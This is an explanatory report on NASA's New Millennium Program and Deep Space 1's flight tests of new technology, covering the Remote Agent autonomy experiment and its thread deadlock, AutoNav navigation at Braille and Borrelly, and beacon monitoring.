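# NASA's New Millennium Program and the flight testing of spacecraft autonomy

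## What was the New Millennium Program, and why fly technologies only to test them?

The New Millennium Program was a series of NASA space missions flown mainly to test new technology rather than to do science. Engineers call this flight validation. They measure how a new technology performs in space before operational missions depend on it. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the program for NASA. *New Millennium Program*, a NASA fact sheet from November 1998, dates its start to 1994, while a JPL web page with the same title gives 1995. The first mission, Deep Space 1, launched on 24 October 1998 with twelve technologies on board, including an ion engine and three experiments in running a spacecraft with less help from the ground. Other missions followed until the funding ended after 2008.

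### "Faster, better, cheaper"

When Daniel Goldin became NASA's administrator in April 1992, the Space Station was years late and billions of dollars over its projected cost, and the Hubble telescope, launched in 1990, was producing blurred images. According to Business of Government's *Transforming Government*, many observers thought NASA's missions were slow and expensive, with equipment already out of date at launch. A presidential commission had recommended raising the agency's budget from $14 billion in 1991 to $30 billion in 2000, but a deal between the President and Congress to limit spending made that impossible.

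Goldin's answer was "faster, better, cheaper", which meant more missions, each smaller, less expensive and quicker to build. NASA never wrote the policy down, and its inspector general criticized it for this in 2001, according to Government Executive's *NASA urged to get serious about 'faster, better, cheaper'* (2001). When a NASA team tried to define the phrase, it found that everyone had their own preferred definition. The word "better" was also confusing. The National Academies cautioned that cost-limited missions might not match the science of their expensive predecessors, and that the new technologies were better mainly because they let NASA maintain a vigorous program at an acceptable cost.

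New Millennium was to supply those technologies. JPL's *Industry Joins in Proposing Ideas for Miniaturized Spacecraft* (1995) described the program as central to Goldin's philosophy and quoted his hope for spacecraft at a tenth of the usual cost and weight. JPL then expected launches as often as once a month by early in the 21st century. By late 1998, NASA wrote of perhaps 10 to 15 launches a year. It was then funding the program at about $60 million a year for space science and $50 million for Earth-orbiting missions.

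### Who pays for going first

In *Results from the Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Mission*, the project's own overview of its first flight, Rayman, Varghese and colleagues (2000) start from the premise that a small spacecraft on a small rocket can do less than a large one unless its parts improve. They argued that with many spacecraft in flight, NASA could accept more risk on each, since losing one would do relatively little harm to the whole program. But the first mission to use a new technology still bears extra cost and risk, and has to divert resources from its science to deal with them.

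The first flight of a new technology benefits every later NASA mission, but the project manager who volunteers for it may lose the project's only spacecraft. Wesley Huntress, who headed space science at NASA while Deep Space 1 was in development, acknowledged in NASA's *Deep Space 1 Launch Press Kit* (1998) that managers of science missions were reluctant to take that risk. The standard example was ion propulsion, which had been in development for several decades, according to NASA's *Program Overview*. It promised to revolutionize space travel if it worked, but NASA considered it too risky to use. New Millennium moved the first use to a separate budget and to a mission with no science requirements to endanger.

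The program therefore had two unusual rules. First, Rayman and colleagues wrote, it had no need to test a technology that did not pose a high risk. Second, a technology could fail, and even destroy the spacecraft, without the mission necessarily being a failure. Engineers had to be able to diagnose the problem so that later missions could avoid it. Many of the new technologies would fly without an equivalent backup.

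The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on diagnosing any failure. Engineers on later missions learn little from a spacecraft that stops transmitting before it returns any measurements. The rule also makes a test flight hard to judge afterwards, since both a working device and a well-understood broken one count in its favour. That judgement therefore depends largely on what NASA and JPL agreed before launch.

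The program later set out more formally when a technology should be flight-tested. *Mid-Technology Readiness Level Technology (TRL) Maturation Planning, TRL Criteria Setting and Assessment* (Stevens and Stocky, 2007), a paper by two JPL engineers on the program's methods, lists several grounds, and a candidate had to meet at least one. Ground tests might be unable to reproduce the space environment, the technology might interact in complex ways with the rest of the spacecraft, or it might bring a revolutionary way of designing, building or operating one. The last two grounds fit autonomy software better, since it can run on a ground computer but works with the whole spacecraft only in flight.

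### How the program chose its technologies

JPL began selecting partners in April 1995 by writing to 300 organisations, and received 232 responses by the 2 May deadline. After a two-month review, NASA picked 23 partners from industry and universities, as JPL's *NASA Selects New Millennium Program Partners* announced. They joined government members on integrated product development teams. By 1998 there were six teams, covering autonomy; communications; microelectronics; instruments for direct measurement and miniature mechanical devices; other instrument technologies; and multifunctional structures. The autonomy team's first outside members included Carnegie Mellon University, Stanford University, Lockheed Martin and TRW.

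NASA described three phases of selection:

- The teams drew up road maps and ranked technologies, working from the needs that a separate group of scientists had identified for missions after 2000.
- Program managers, consulting the scientists and the flight teams, narrowed the list by effect on science, cost, novelty and how much risk a flight would remove.
- A technology then had to pass a series of readiness checkpoints on time to get its place on a spacecraft.

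NASA chose JPL to manage the program partly for its expertise in advanced space technology, including at its Microdevices Laboratory. It chose the outside team members largely for the technology concepts they proposed, so organisations with technologies to fly also helped decide which ones were selected. The second phase offered some protection against this conflict of interest, but JPL, which ran that phase, was also a technology developer.

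NASA explicitly included autonomy in its guidelines to the program because mission operations took a significant part of the science budget, Rayman and colleagues explained. People on the ground normally work out a spacecraft's position from radio tracking, plan its activities and watch its health. This requires staff and time on the Deep Space Network, the large radio antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft. Deep Space 1's operations team, which its managers considered small, still averaged about 50 full-time posts. If NASA got the fleet it wanted, many spacecraft would be competing for the same antennas at once. Software that navigated on board would need less tracking and a smaller navigation team, and a spacecraft that could signal "all is well" with a simple tone would leave the large antennas free for others.

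### Technology readiness levels

NASA measures the maturity of a technology on a scale of nine steps. The agency had used the scale on and off for years before Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, defined each step in a white paper:

1. Researchers have observed and reported the basic principles.
2. They have formulated a concept or an application.
3. Analysis and experiment have shown that the critical function works in principle.
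4. A component, or a rough assembly of parts, works in the laboratory.
5. It works in a relevant environment, such as a vacuum chamber with simulated sunlight.
6. A prototype or representative model of the system works in a relevant environment, on the ground or in space.
7. A prototype of the system works in space.
8. The actual system is complete and has passed its qualification tests.
9. The actual system has worked in successful mission operations.

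Mankins gave the planned New Millennium flights as an example of level 7. NASA had not always carried out this step, and Mankins thought it was normally needed only when a technology was critical to the mission and relatively risky. He saw the step as meant more to give engineers and managers confidence than to advance research. A technology that passed such a test was still two levels below "flight proven".

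By 2007 the program required a technology to reach level 4 on the scale before preliminary design began and level 6 before engineers started to assemble the spacecraft. The flight itself was meant to bring it to level 7. Stevens and Stocky defined "validation" strictly, as test data showing that engineers understood the physics of the technology well enough for a model to predict the results. The aim was to validate the advance rather than "the widget", so that a later mission could confidently use a different size or configuration. This definition suits an engine or a solar panel, but it is harder to see what a first-principles model would be for planning software, which can face a vast number of situations when a flight can test only a few.

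### What counted as success on Deep Space 1

Thirty-nine months before launch, when Deep Space 1 was first studied, its managers knew only that it should launch sometime in 1998 and test solar electric propulsion and other, still unidentified technologies in deep space. They settled the main requirements 26 months before launch. Rayman and colleagues called the schedule unprecedentedly short for a modern NASA deep-space mission, and working that quickly was part of the experiment. The budget was $152.3 million, of which $94.8 million went to development before launch, $43.5 million to the launch, $10.3 million to operations and only $3.7 million to science.

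NASA Headquarters and JPL agreed on four criteria for Deep Space 1's "complete mission success". The first required the mission to demonstrate five specified technologies in flight and measure how well they performed, and to do the same for any three of six others.

| Technology | What it was | Place in the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Ion propulsion (solar electric propulsion) | Engine that accelerates charged xenon atoms, using solar power | Required |
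| Solar concentrator arrays | Panels with 720 lenses that focus sunlight onto small cells | Required |
| AutoNav | Onboard navigation from pictures of asteroids and stars | Required |
| Miniature camera and imaging spectrometer | Visible, infrared and ultraviolet instruments in one 12 kg package | Required |
| Small deep space transponder | 3 kg radio that combines several separate units | Required |
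| Ka-band power amplifier | Amplifier for a higher-frequency radio link | Any three of these six |
| Beacon monitor operations | Four tones to tell the ground how urgently the spacecraft needs attention | Any three of these six |
| Remote Agent | AI software to plan and carry out activities from high-level goals | Any three of these six |
| Low-power electronics | Test circuits running at 0.9 volts | Any three of these six |
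| Power actuation and switching module | Compact electronic power switches | Any three of these six |
| Multifunctional structure | Load-bearing panel with built-in electronics and heat control | Any three of these six |
| Plasma instrument | Combined ion and electron spectrometer | Not counted |

The criteria excluded the plasma instrument because it was so late that, six weeks before launch, nobody could be sure it would be ready. It flew anyway and worked well.

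The second criterion required the team to collect the data by 30 September 1999, and to analyse them and pass the results to interested organisations by 1 March 2000. The third required the ion engine to put the spacecraft on course to meet an asteroid in fiscal year 1999. The fourth required the team to assess how the engine affected the spacecraft and how it might disturb scientific instruments on later missions. The project planned a primary mission of about a year to save money and get answers to prospective users quickly. Its managers accepted that a short flight could not test how long the technologies would last.

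The mission could hardly do without most of the five required technologies. The solar arrays, the transponder and AutoNav had to work straight after launch, because the batteries held only a few hours of energy. The Remote Agent, by far the most ambitious autonomy software on board, was optional, and Deep Space 1 could have met every criterion without switching it on. To meet the launch date, the team left some software unfinished, and the spacecraft launched without some of the functions needed to test five of the six optional technologies, including the Remote Agent. If the later software uploads had failed, only the radio amplifier could have counted towards the three optional technologies the mission had to test.

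The first criterion also set no minimum level of performance. The team had to "quantify the performance" of each technology, and Rayman and colleagues pointed out that this wording allowed for some of them not working at all. The camera's ultraviolet channel never returned usable data, yet Rayman and colleagues could report that every technology except AutoNav had received all of its required testing by the end of June 1999. AutoNav still had 5% of its testing to complete at the asteroid. These percentages measure how much of the test plan the team completed, not how well the technologies worked.

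### The validation reports

A test flight is useful to other missions only if their planners learn what happened. The project presented its results at a symposium in February 2000, just inside the deadline, and JPL then published them as Publication 00-10, *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Reports*. It lists the overview by Rayman and colleagues and twelve reports on individual technologies, two of them on the ion propulsion system. The reports were intended for people planning later missions. In NASA's later description of the program's process, a project's last task was to document its results and distribute the report for use in future science missions.

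For most of the technologies, the overview explains what the device or software does and who built it, compares measurements in flight with predictions from before launch, and describes what went wrong. It often adds what a later user should change. For example, stray light spoiled some of the camera's pictures, and the remedy was to mount the instrument differently and change its internal baffles.

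The coverage was uneven. JPL's *DS1 Technology Validation Reports* (2000), the online index to the collection, lists no separate report on the camera, although the camera was one of the five required technologies and had two known faults. In April 2004 the same page still listed the reports for Deep Space 2 (launched in 1999) and Earth Observing 1 (launched in 2000) as "TBD".

Four people at JPL wrote the overview, including Rayman, the mission's chief engineer. They concluded that any informed user would now face lower risk and cost, which was the result the program existed to produce. They openly reported faults, including a software bug that interrupted the Remote Agent's first experiment. But developers who report on their own work also choose the tests and decide which problems were minor. This matters more for autonomy software, where the value of a test depends heavily on which situations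 the team thought to try, than for an engine, whose thrust radio tracking can measure independently.

For two of its last projects, Space Technology 8 and 9, the program brought in boards of independent experts. The boards agreed on criteria with each technology's developers, then judged whether the technology had met them. Stevens and Stocky wrote that the process had to be objective and look objective. They also noted that the experts, like the developers, were "interested in successful validation". The boards assessed readiness levels 4 to 6, which came before launch, and neither project flew.

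## What happened when the Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1?

The Remote Agent planned and ran Deep Space 1's activities for 29 hours on 17 and 18 May 1999, and for another six hours on 21 May. Deep Space 1 was then nearly 120 million km from Earth. JPL announced the Remote Agent as the first artificial intelligence software to have primary command of a spacecraft. Engineers ended the first run early because a timing bug had frozen part of the software while the ion engine was still firing. The team still met all its objectives by the end of the week, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

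### Goals instead of timed commands

Spacecraft operators normally send up a sequence, a list of detailed, timed commands. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues write in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that a large, highly skilled team builds every sequence to obey all known operating rules. One such rule on Deep Space 1 was that the camera should not take pictures while the engine was thrusting. The operators have to predict the spacecraft's condition, and if a fault makes their prediction wrong, the spacecraft usually has to wait for them to resolve the problem.

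The Remote Agent received goals and worked out the commands itself. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the team's validation report, lists only two goals for the flight: spend an hour a day finding the spacecraft's position with AutoNav, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The software derived the commands from the spacecraft's current condition and an onboard model of the spacecraft that included the operating rules. The reasoning programs were general-purpose, so another mission could in principle reuse them with a new model.

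NASA had planned a larger role for this software. Engineers from JPL and NASA's Ames Research Center built a prototype in six months in 1995, and its success led NASA to select the Remote Agent as part of the autonomy software that was to fly Deep Space 1. In March 1997 the project overhauled that plan and instead based its flight software on that of the Mars Pathfinder lander. The Remote Agent became an experiment that would last six days at most and control only some of the spacecraft's systems. By then NASA had spent $5 million of the $8 million that the Remote Agent eventually cost.

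### How the software handled a stuck camera switch

The Remote Agent had four parts: a mission manager, a planner/scheduler, an executive and a diagnosis and recovery module called Livingstone. One of the faults in the flight test, a camera that would not switch off, involved all four.

The mission manager held the goals for the whole experiment and gave the planner those for the next period. The planner then laid out activities and conditions on parallel timelines, including ones for the camera, the engine and the spacecraft's pointing direction. The model set constraints between them. Thrusting, for example, needed 2,416 watts, a constant pointing direction, and an engine in standby immediately before and after. The planner added activities to an incomplete plan until every constraint held, and went back and tried another choice whenever it reached a dead end. A finished plan had only 15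 to 25 activities for the executive to carry out, but took 50 to 90 minutes to generate on the spacecraft's slow processor.

The executive broke each activity down into commands. When the plan required the camera to be off, it sent a command to the camera's power switch. Livingstone tracked the commands and compared the sensor readings with its model's predictions. The readings after this command still showed the camera on, so Livingstone searched for the most likely combination of component states that fit all the evidence. The switch might have stuck, but the model also included sensor failures, so the reading might have been false.

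The executive then requested a repair from Livingstone, which searched for the least demanding action that might restore the required state, such as sending the command again. Plans included some spare time, so a quick repair did not disrupt the rest of the plan. In this case, repeated attempts failed and Livingstone classed the switch as permanently stuck. The executive discarded the remaining plan, put the spacecraft in a safe standby state and requested a new plan. The planner used the remaining goals from the mission manager and the spacecraft's new condition from the executive to produce a plan that left the camera on and allowed for the power it used.

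The switch was actually working. The team simulated this fault and the three others in the flight by feeding the software false readings, since nothing was certain to break during the test. This was a fair test of whether the four parts worked together on board, but the team had chosen the faults and rehearsed them on the ground. The flight is therefore much weaker evidence of how the software would have handled an unexpected fault.

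The Remote Agent would also have responded to real faults in the systems it controlled. If it failed to fix one quickly enough, the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection would have shut the Remote Agent down and taken over. A single command, from the ground or from the fault protection, could disable the experiment. Nayak and colleagues considered this tight control important in convincing the project that operators could easily take back the spacecraft.

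### Testing on the ground

Software that writes its own plans can behave in far more ways than a fixed sequence can, and the most realistic testbeds were scarce and ran no faster than real time. On one of them, the "Hotbench", the team managed only ten tests in four weeks. It therefore ran most of its tests on cheap, fast simulations and kept the realistic testbeds for normal operation and for checks that the spacecraft would stay safe. Bernard and colleagues give these figures for the main testbeds:

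| Testbed | Equipment | Top speed | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | Team's own simulator | 35 times real time | 269 of the planner, repeated for six releases |
| Babybed | Ordinary processor, team's own simulator | 7 times real time | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
| Papabed | Flight-type processor, official simulators | Real time | 10, run once |
| Hotbench | Flight-type processor, some spare flight hardware | Real time | 10, repeated for two releases |
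| Deep Space 1 testbed | Flight-type processor, some spare flight hardware | Real time | 2, on the final release |

The Remote Agent first ran with the actual flight software in November 1998, a month after launch.

The published bug counts differ. Nayak and colleagues write that the team found and resolved over 800 bugs in six months on the low-fidelity testbeds, while the validation report counts 580 problem reports from all sources over two years. Developers often fixed bugs without filing a report, which may explain part of the difference.

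The planner was the hardest part to test. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes its inputs with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the length of a turn and the number of asteroids to photograph. Three values for each would give about 3.5 billion combinations. The team instead used a "Latin squares" or all-pairs method, which picks a small set of cases so that every pair of parameter values appears in at least one case. The number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so a few hundred can cover even a large system. Running and analysing 289 cases still took six work-weeks, mostly because people had to update the tests and work out why a plan had failed.

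All-pairs testing reliably finds a bug that depends on one or two values, but can miss one that needs three particular values. The team found one such bug by luck during integration. It depended on the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next session of navigation pictures, and the length of the turn from the thrusting direction to the first asteroid. Presumably a slow start and a long turn caused trouble only if the next session was also soon. The all-pairs cases, together with a simpler set that changed one value at a time, caught 88% of the known bugs that produced a wrong plan or no plan, but only about half of those in the planner's interfaces and search engine.

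Testers had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. In March 1999, the project asked the team to leave the camera on after each use because of concerns about temperature. It also asked them to limit thrusting to about 12 hours so that the spacecraft would stay on course for its asteroid encounter in July. The team compressed its six-day test into two days. This removed the slack between activities, and the planner more often ran out of time before it found a plan.

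It was too late to redo all the tests, so the team concentrated on when the planner might have to restart after a fault. It could restart at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. The engineers identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 cases at, near or between them. These exposed two more bugs. The analysis also showed that the planner would find no plan for about 0.5% of start times, or roughly 14 minutes of the two days, so the team prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if that happened. This method needed far fewer tests than an exhaustive search and targeted them better than the all-pairs method, but it depended on experts who knew the model well enough to pick the right times.

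From January 1999 a board of senior project members had to approve every bug fix. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Any change meant retesting the whole system, and there was less and less time for that. The board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and restrict the test so that the software would not trigger it.

### The flight

The project had set aside three weeks for the Remote Agent, starting on 10 May. The first test was to be a cautious 12-hour run that would execute a plan written on the ground and leave the ion engine off. On 6 May an unrelated problem put Deep Space 1 into a safe state, and recovery took about a week. The project then took back the third week to prepare for the asteroid encounter. With one week left, it agreed to skip the 12-hour run and go straight to the two-day test.

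Telemetry confirmed the Remote Agent's start at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. The planner's developers soon grew worried because it was backtracking much more than in a ground test the day before. They later found that the asteroid file on the spacecraft differed from the one on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem, but it still produced a correct plan. Bernard and colleagues admitted that their discomfort mirrored the objections of autonomy's critics.

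The Remote Agent responded to the simulated camera fault, made a new plan, turned the spacecraft, took the asteroid pictures and started thrusting without trouble. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that it had not turned the engine off as planned. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger. Engineers sent low-level commands through the executive to gather information and then stopped the experiment, which had met an estimated 70% of its objectives.

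### The deadlock

By late Tuesday afternoon the team had traced the problem to two threads in the executive. Threads are parts of a program that run side by side while the processor switches between them. Each of these two waited at certain points for a signal from the other. A counter recorded how many signals had been sent, so that a thread could check whether it had missed one while it was busy. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the faulty code, which could fail in four steps:

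1. The first thread checks the counter, finds no new signal and goes on to the instruction to wait for one.
2. Before it carries out that instruction, the processor switches to the second thread, which sends the signal and raises the counter. The first thread is not yet waiting, so the signal has no effect.
3. The processor switches back to the first thread, which starts waiting for the signal that it has just missed.
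4. The second thread finishes its work and waits for a reply, which the first thread can send only after it wakes.

Both threads then wait forever (a deadlock). Whether this happens depends on which thread gets there first (a race condition). The executive could no longer carry out the plan, including the command to turn off the engine. The fix is a "critical section", which prevents the processor from switching threads between the check and the wait.

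The team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug, according to the planner's developer, Nicola Muscettola. The bug occurred only if the second thread sent its signal in the short gap between the first thread's check and its wait. Small differences in the computer's workload can change that timing, so more runs of the same tests would not necessarily have found the bug.

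According to the technical reports, engineers diagnosed the deadlock, and the software's detailed telemetry and ability to accept low-level commands helped them greatly. Livingstone's model covered only the spacecraft's hardware, and the executive had no way out of its own deadlock. JPL's press release went further than the reports, presenting the episode as a success in which the Remote Agent had itself provided "all the clues" to the fault.

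### The second run

The team wrote a patch and designed a new six-hour test to cover the remaining objectives, and tried both on the Papabed overnight, in about 10 hours. On Wednesday the project accepted the new test but refused to send the patch because it had not been tested enough to trust. The bug was unlikely to recur in six hours, and the team had a procedure ready in case it did. Nayak and colleagues took the quick approval as strong evidence of the project's confidence. The decision was also made easier because the project could disable the software at any time and had just seen it fail harmlessly.

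The second run began on Friday morning with the bug still in the code. When the Remote Agent tried to start the ion engine, a message confirming a change in the engine's state was lost somewhere between the flight software and the program that linked it to the Remote Agent. The executive correctly responded to the missing confirmation by stopping the start-up sequence, but the Remote Agent's record of the engine's state was now wrong. The team knew that the software was vulnerable to lost messages and that repeating the readings periodically would have avoided the problem, but had considered this outside the scope of an experiment. The error was harmless. According to the validation report, nobody had found out why the message disappeared.

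The run continued through three more simulated faults. The Remote Agent restored an electronics unit by resetting it, correctly traced the second fault to a sensor rather than the device it was measuring, and switched to another set of thrusters when a thruster appeared to be stuck off.

### What "100% of validation objectives" meant

Nayak and colleagues list 13 objectives for the flight: five for the planner, five for the executive and three for Livingstone. They include generating plans on board, making a new plan after a failure, recognising a failed plan and confirming that commands had worked. The software could meet each objective by performing the task once. None specified a number of successes, an error rate or a length of time without human help, so a deadlock that stopped the experiment did not reduce the number of objectives met.

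The claim is therefore compatible with what happened. The flight showed for the first time that this combination of planning, execution and diagnosis could run on a real spacecraft's computer and command its hardware, but not that the software was reliable. Two unplanned software problems in 35 hours would be a poor record for a system meant to run a spacecraft unsupervised for weeks, even if one of them began outside the Remote Agent. The planner made no errors in flight, yet Smith and colleagues, who had tested it, wrote that they had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability".

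One of the executive's objectives was to carry out plans from the ground as well as its own, and the cancelled 12-hour run was designed to show this. Neither the validation report nor Nayak and colleagues explain which of the later runs showed it instead.

### Could formal analysis have found the bug?

Another group at NASA Ames had found a bug of the same kind in the executive two years earlier. In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues examined part of the executive's code with SPIN, a model checker. A model checker works through every order in which threads can run in a simplified model of the program, while testing tries only some of them. If an order breaks a stated rule, the model checker prints the steps that led to the violation.

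The group reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which took about 12 person-weeks. It then checked two rules: a task must release everything it has reserved before ending, and a task must be halted if a condition it depends on stops being true. Each check took 20 seconds or less. The group found five errors, four of which broke one of the rules, while the fifth only wasted time. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found them. In one case, a background task checked for changes, found none and began to wait, missing any change that came between the check and the wait. Havelund and colleagues recommended a critical section around these two steps, which the code that failed in flight also needed.

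After the deadlock, the group tried to find the bug without being told where it was. The group received the executive's code on the Friday of the second run. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines and passed them to colleagues without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning the colleagues had written a small model in Java, and the group's new tool, Java PathFinder, translated it for SPIN, which found the same deadlock that had occurred in flight.

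This is good evidence that model checking could have caught the bug before launch, but the weekend exercise was easier than a real search would have been. The group knew that something had gone wrong in communication between two processes, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997. The 1997 study could not have found this bug, because the developers wrote the faulty code after the study ended. The study was in any case meant to evaluate the method, and the group did not have the resources to check the whole executive. But it had already identified the mistake and the remedy, so searching the new code for the same pattern might have been enough to catch the bug.

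The Remote Agent's developers drew a similar lesson. They had concentrated their formal tests on the model of the spacecraft and had tested the reasoning programs mainly as a side effect. Bernard and colleagues recommended using formal methods on those programs, since several missions could share the cost. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022), a JPL researcher's review of later autonomy software, found that most projects still relied on testing and human review, and used formal methods mainly through automatic code checkers. Chien attributed this to the effort of writing precise specifications, the difficulty of representing time and resources, the huge number of cases to search, and the shortage of experts.

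## How well did Deep Space 1's navigation, beacon and ion propulsion systems work?

Deep Space 1 depended on AutoNav and the ion engine for months, so both were tested for longer than the Remote Agent. After one failed start, the engine performed almost exactly as engineers had predicted. AutoNav eventually navigated the spacecraft for five weeks without help, but it failed to track the first asteroid the mission visited. The beacon system worked in trials, but NASA had no way to assign a ground antenna to a spacecraft at short notice, which limited the system's use.

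### How AutoNav worked

When an observer moves, a nearby object seems to shift against a distant background. AutoNav used this shift to work out the spacecraft's position from pictures of asteroids among the stars. It stored the orbits of several dozen asteroids and the positions of more than 200,000 stars. About once a week it went through these steps:

1. With the engine off, it turned the spacecraft towards several asteroids in turn and photographed them.
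2. It measured where each asteroid appeared among the stars. The spacecraft drifted during long exposures, which smeared every object into the same squiggle, so the software used one squiggle as a template to find the others.
3. It combined about a month of measurements with a model of the forces on the spacecraft, including gravity, sunlight and thrust, to estimate position and velocity.
4. It projected the path to the next target. If the spacecraft was going to miss, it changed the direction and length of the coming engine burns.
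5. It turned the spacecraft, started the ion engine, and updated the thrust direction and power every 12 hours.

Operators still supplied the list of asteroids and decided when AutoNav could take pictures or use the engine.

Each pixel of the camera covered an angle of 13 microradians, which spans 975 km at a distance of 75 million km. AutoNav had to find the spacecraft's position to within 250 km, so with an asteroid that far away it had to measure the asteroid's position in each picture to about a quarter of a pixel, or average out the errors over many pictures.

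### Stray light and the measured errors

The camera made this much harder. According to JPL's validation report on AutoNav, the original design assumed exposures of up to 200 seconds, but in some directions stray sunlight saturated the camera in as little as five seconds. This made about three-quarters of the suitable asteroids unusable. The optics also distorted the pictures by up to five pixels, equivalent to almost 4,900 km at the distance above.

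AutoNav could not process any of the pictures from its sessions in December 1998 and early January 1999. The team rewrote the image processing, and on 22 February the software computed its first usable orbit on board, mostly from measurements that engineers had prepared on the ground. This orbit differed from the one found by radio tracking by about 4,000 km and 2 m/s. Another update in June subtracted a background picture from each image to remove stray light and improved the correction for image distortion.

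Rayman and colleagues reported that, after tuning, AutoNav's estimates typically differed from radio tracking by less than 1,000 km and 0.4 m/s. The differences fell below 400 km and 0.2 m/s when engineers on the ground removed some of the images. The AutoNav team wrote that the software met its 250 km requirement on several occasions but could not do so consistently unless people edited the data. Six of its estimates between 16 and 24 July 1999 were 572 to 811 km off. Errors of this size matter little in the middle of a long flight, where the team considered even 10,000 km adequate.

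The team also counted generously in its summary table. About 500 of roughly 1,500 attempts to process a picture succeeded, yet the table lists zero failures because the team counted only those due to AutoNav itself or its misuse. The camera was the main cause of the failures, but a later mission would also depend on its camera, so the success rate is as relevant to its planners as the cause.

### The Braille encounter

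Rayman and colleagues wrote their overview before Deep Space 1 reached the asteroid Braille on 29 July 1999. The plan was to pass the asteroid, which was roughly 2 km across, at 15.5 km/s and 15 km from its centre. Earlier missions had photographed a whole patch of sky around an asteroid's predicted position, which left many of their pictures empty. AutoNav was supposed to find Braille in its own pictures during the last half hour and keep the camera pointed at it.

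A rehearsal on 13 July went well. The software drew a fictitious asteroid into the camera's pictures and tracked it until 30 seconds before closest approach. But the team chose the simulated asteroid's brightness, so the rehearsal did not test whether the software could track one fainter than they expected.

AutoNav first detected the real Braille about 17 hours before the encounter. When it tried to store the results, a programming error made it write past the end of a list in memory, and the computer restarted. Recovery normally took a day or two, but the team finished it in just over three hours. They used three of the pictures to design a last course correction. People on the ground designed all three corrections the spacecraft made in the final week, although AutoNav was meant to design them itself.

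Twenty-seven minutes before closest approach, AutoNav switched from the camera's main detector to a smaller one. Tests before launch had shown that a large, bright object would smear across the main detector's pictures, and the team expected Braille to be bright. Braille was five to ten times fainter than expected, partly because of its irregular shape and the viewing angle. The smaller detector also responded very weakly to faint light, and the team had not properly measured this response. Braille therefore never crossed the brightness threshold for tracking. Another signal, probably a cosmic ray, did cross it, and AutoNav shifted its aim by a quarter of the detector's field of view.

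Deep Space 1 passed about 26 km from Braille without taking a close-up picture. It took its first successful pictures 15 minutes later, from about 14,000 km away. According to the AutoNav team, the false signal made little difference because the exposures were too short and the computer had no room to keep the earlier pictures.

The team later ran the tracking software on pictures the main detector had taken after the flyby. One picture was enough for an accurate position, and the team concluded that the encounter would probably have succeeded with that detector. This is plausible because the main detector had already found Braille from much further away, but Braille was also brighter after the flyby than before. Later missions could learn from the failure not to rely on a forecast of the target's brightness or trust a signal that appears only once.

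After a similar memory fault in August, engineers from outside the team reviewed AutoNav's code and found two or three less serious problems. AutoNav then navigated from 27 September to 1 November with no updates from the ground, which freed the radio navigation staff to work on other missions. This is the best evidence that AutoNav could provide the savings NASA wanted, though it covers only five weeks.

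### The star tracker failure and Comet Borrelly

In November 1999 Deep Space 1 lost its star tracker, the device that measured which way it was pointing. *The Deep Space 1 Extended Mission* (Rayman, 2002) describes a seven-month rescue in which engineers wrote software to make the science camera lock on to a bright star instead. The ion engine could then thrust only in directions where the camera had a suitable star, so the team redesigned the route to use only those directions. The delay ruled out a planned visit to Comet Wilson–Harrington, leaving Comet Borrelly as the only target.

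The rescue also used a lot of hydrazine, the fuel for the small thrusters that turned the spacecraft. Only about 9 kg of the original 31 kg remained by the end of September 2000. To save fuel, the team kept the ion engine running at low power and steadied the spacecraft by tilting the engine. The mission had 18 full-time posts in the year before it reached the comet.

The team loaded new tracking software in March 2001. To avoid another false signal, the software looked for an object of plausible size and brightness whose position stayed consistent from one picture to the next. This time the pictures came from the main detector. Operators also prepared three sets of exposure times and could select one with a single command, based on pictures taken 11 hours before the flyby.

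AutoNav no longer navigated between targets, so people on the ground steered the spacecraft to Borrelly. The first set of pictures held only a faint, doubtful signal, but a second set, taken on 29 August 2001, clearly showed the comet about 1,500 km from its predicted position. According to the navigators' account, which JPL included with the AutoNav report, they handled this by calculating every correction relative to where the spacecraft saw the comet. *Navigation of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft at Borrelly* (Bhaskaran, Riedel and colleagues, 2002) puts the final accuracy at better than 10 km. This must refer to how accurately they knew the spacecraft's path, because it aimed to pass the comet at 2,000 km and passed at 2,170 km, according to Sky & Telescope's *Meet Comet Borrelly*.

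On 22 September 2001 the tracking software started taking pictures about 30 minutes before closest approach. It did not act on them for the first 20 minutes, while the comet slowly drifted away from the centre of the view. Its first correction brought the comet back near the centre, and it then updated its aim with every picture until about two minutes before closest approach. The best picture had a resolution of 46 metres per pixel, the sharpest view of a comet's nucleus at the time. The flyby showed that the tracking could work on a real target, though it had succeeded in only one of two attempts.

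### Beacon monitor operations

A spacecraft normally sends detailed data about its health on a schedule, whether or not anything has happened. With beacon monitoring, it assesses its own condition and sends one of four tones:

| Tone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Nominal | All is well, and the ground need not collect any data |
| Interesting | Something unusual but not urgent has happened, so make contact when convenient |
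| Important | Make contact within a certain time, or the spacecraft may lose data or get worse |
| Urgent | The spacecraft has an emergency that it cannot fix |

Each of the four messages was a pair of radio frequencies, 20, 25, 30 or 35 kHz above and below the transmitter's main frequency. The receiver only had to tell these four signals apart, so it could add up a very weak one over many minutes, which let a smaller antenna detect it.

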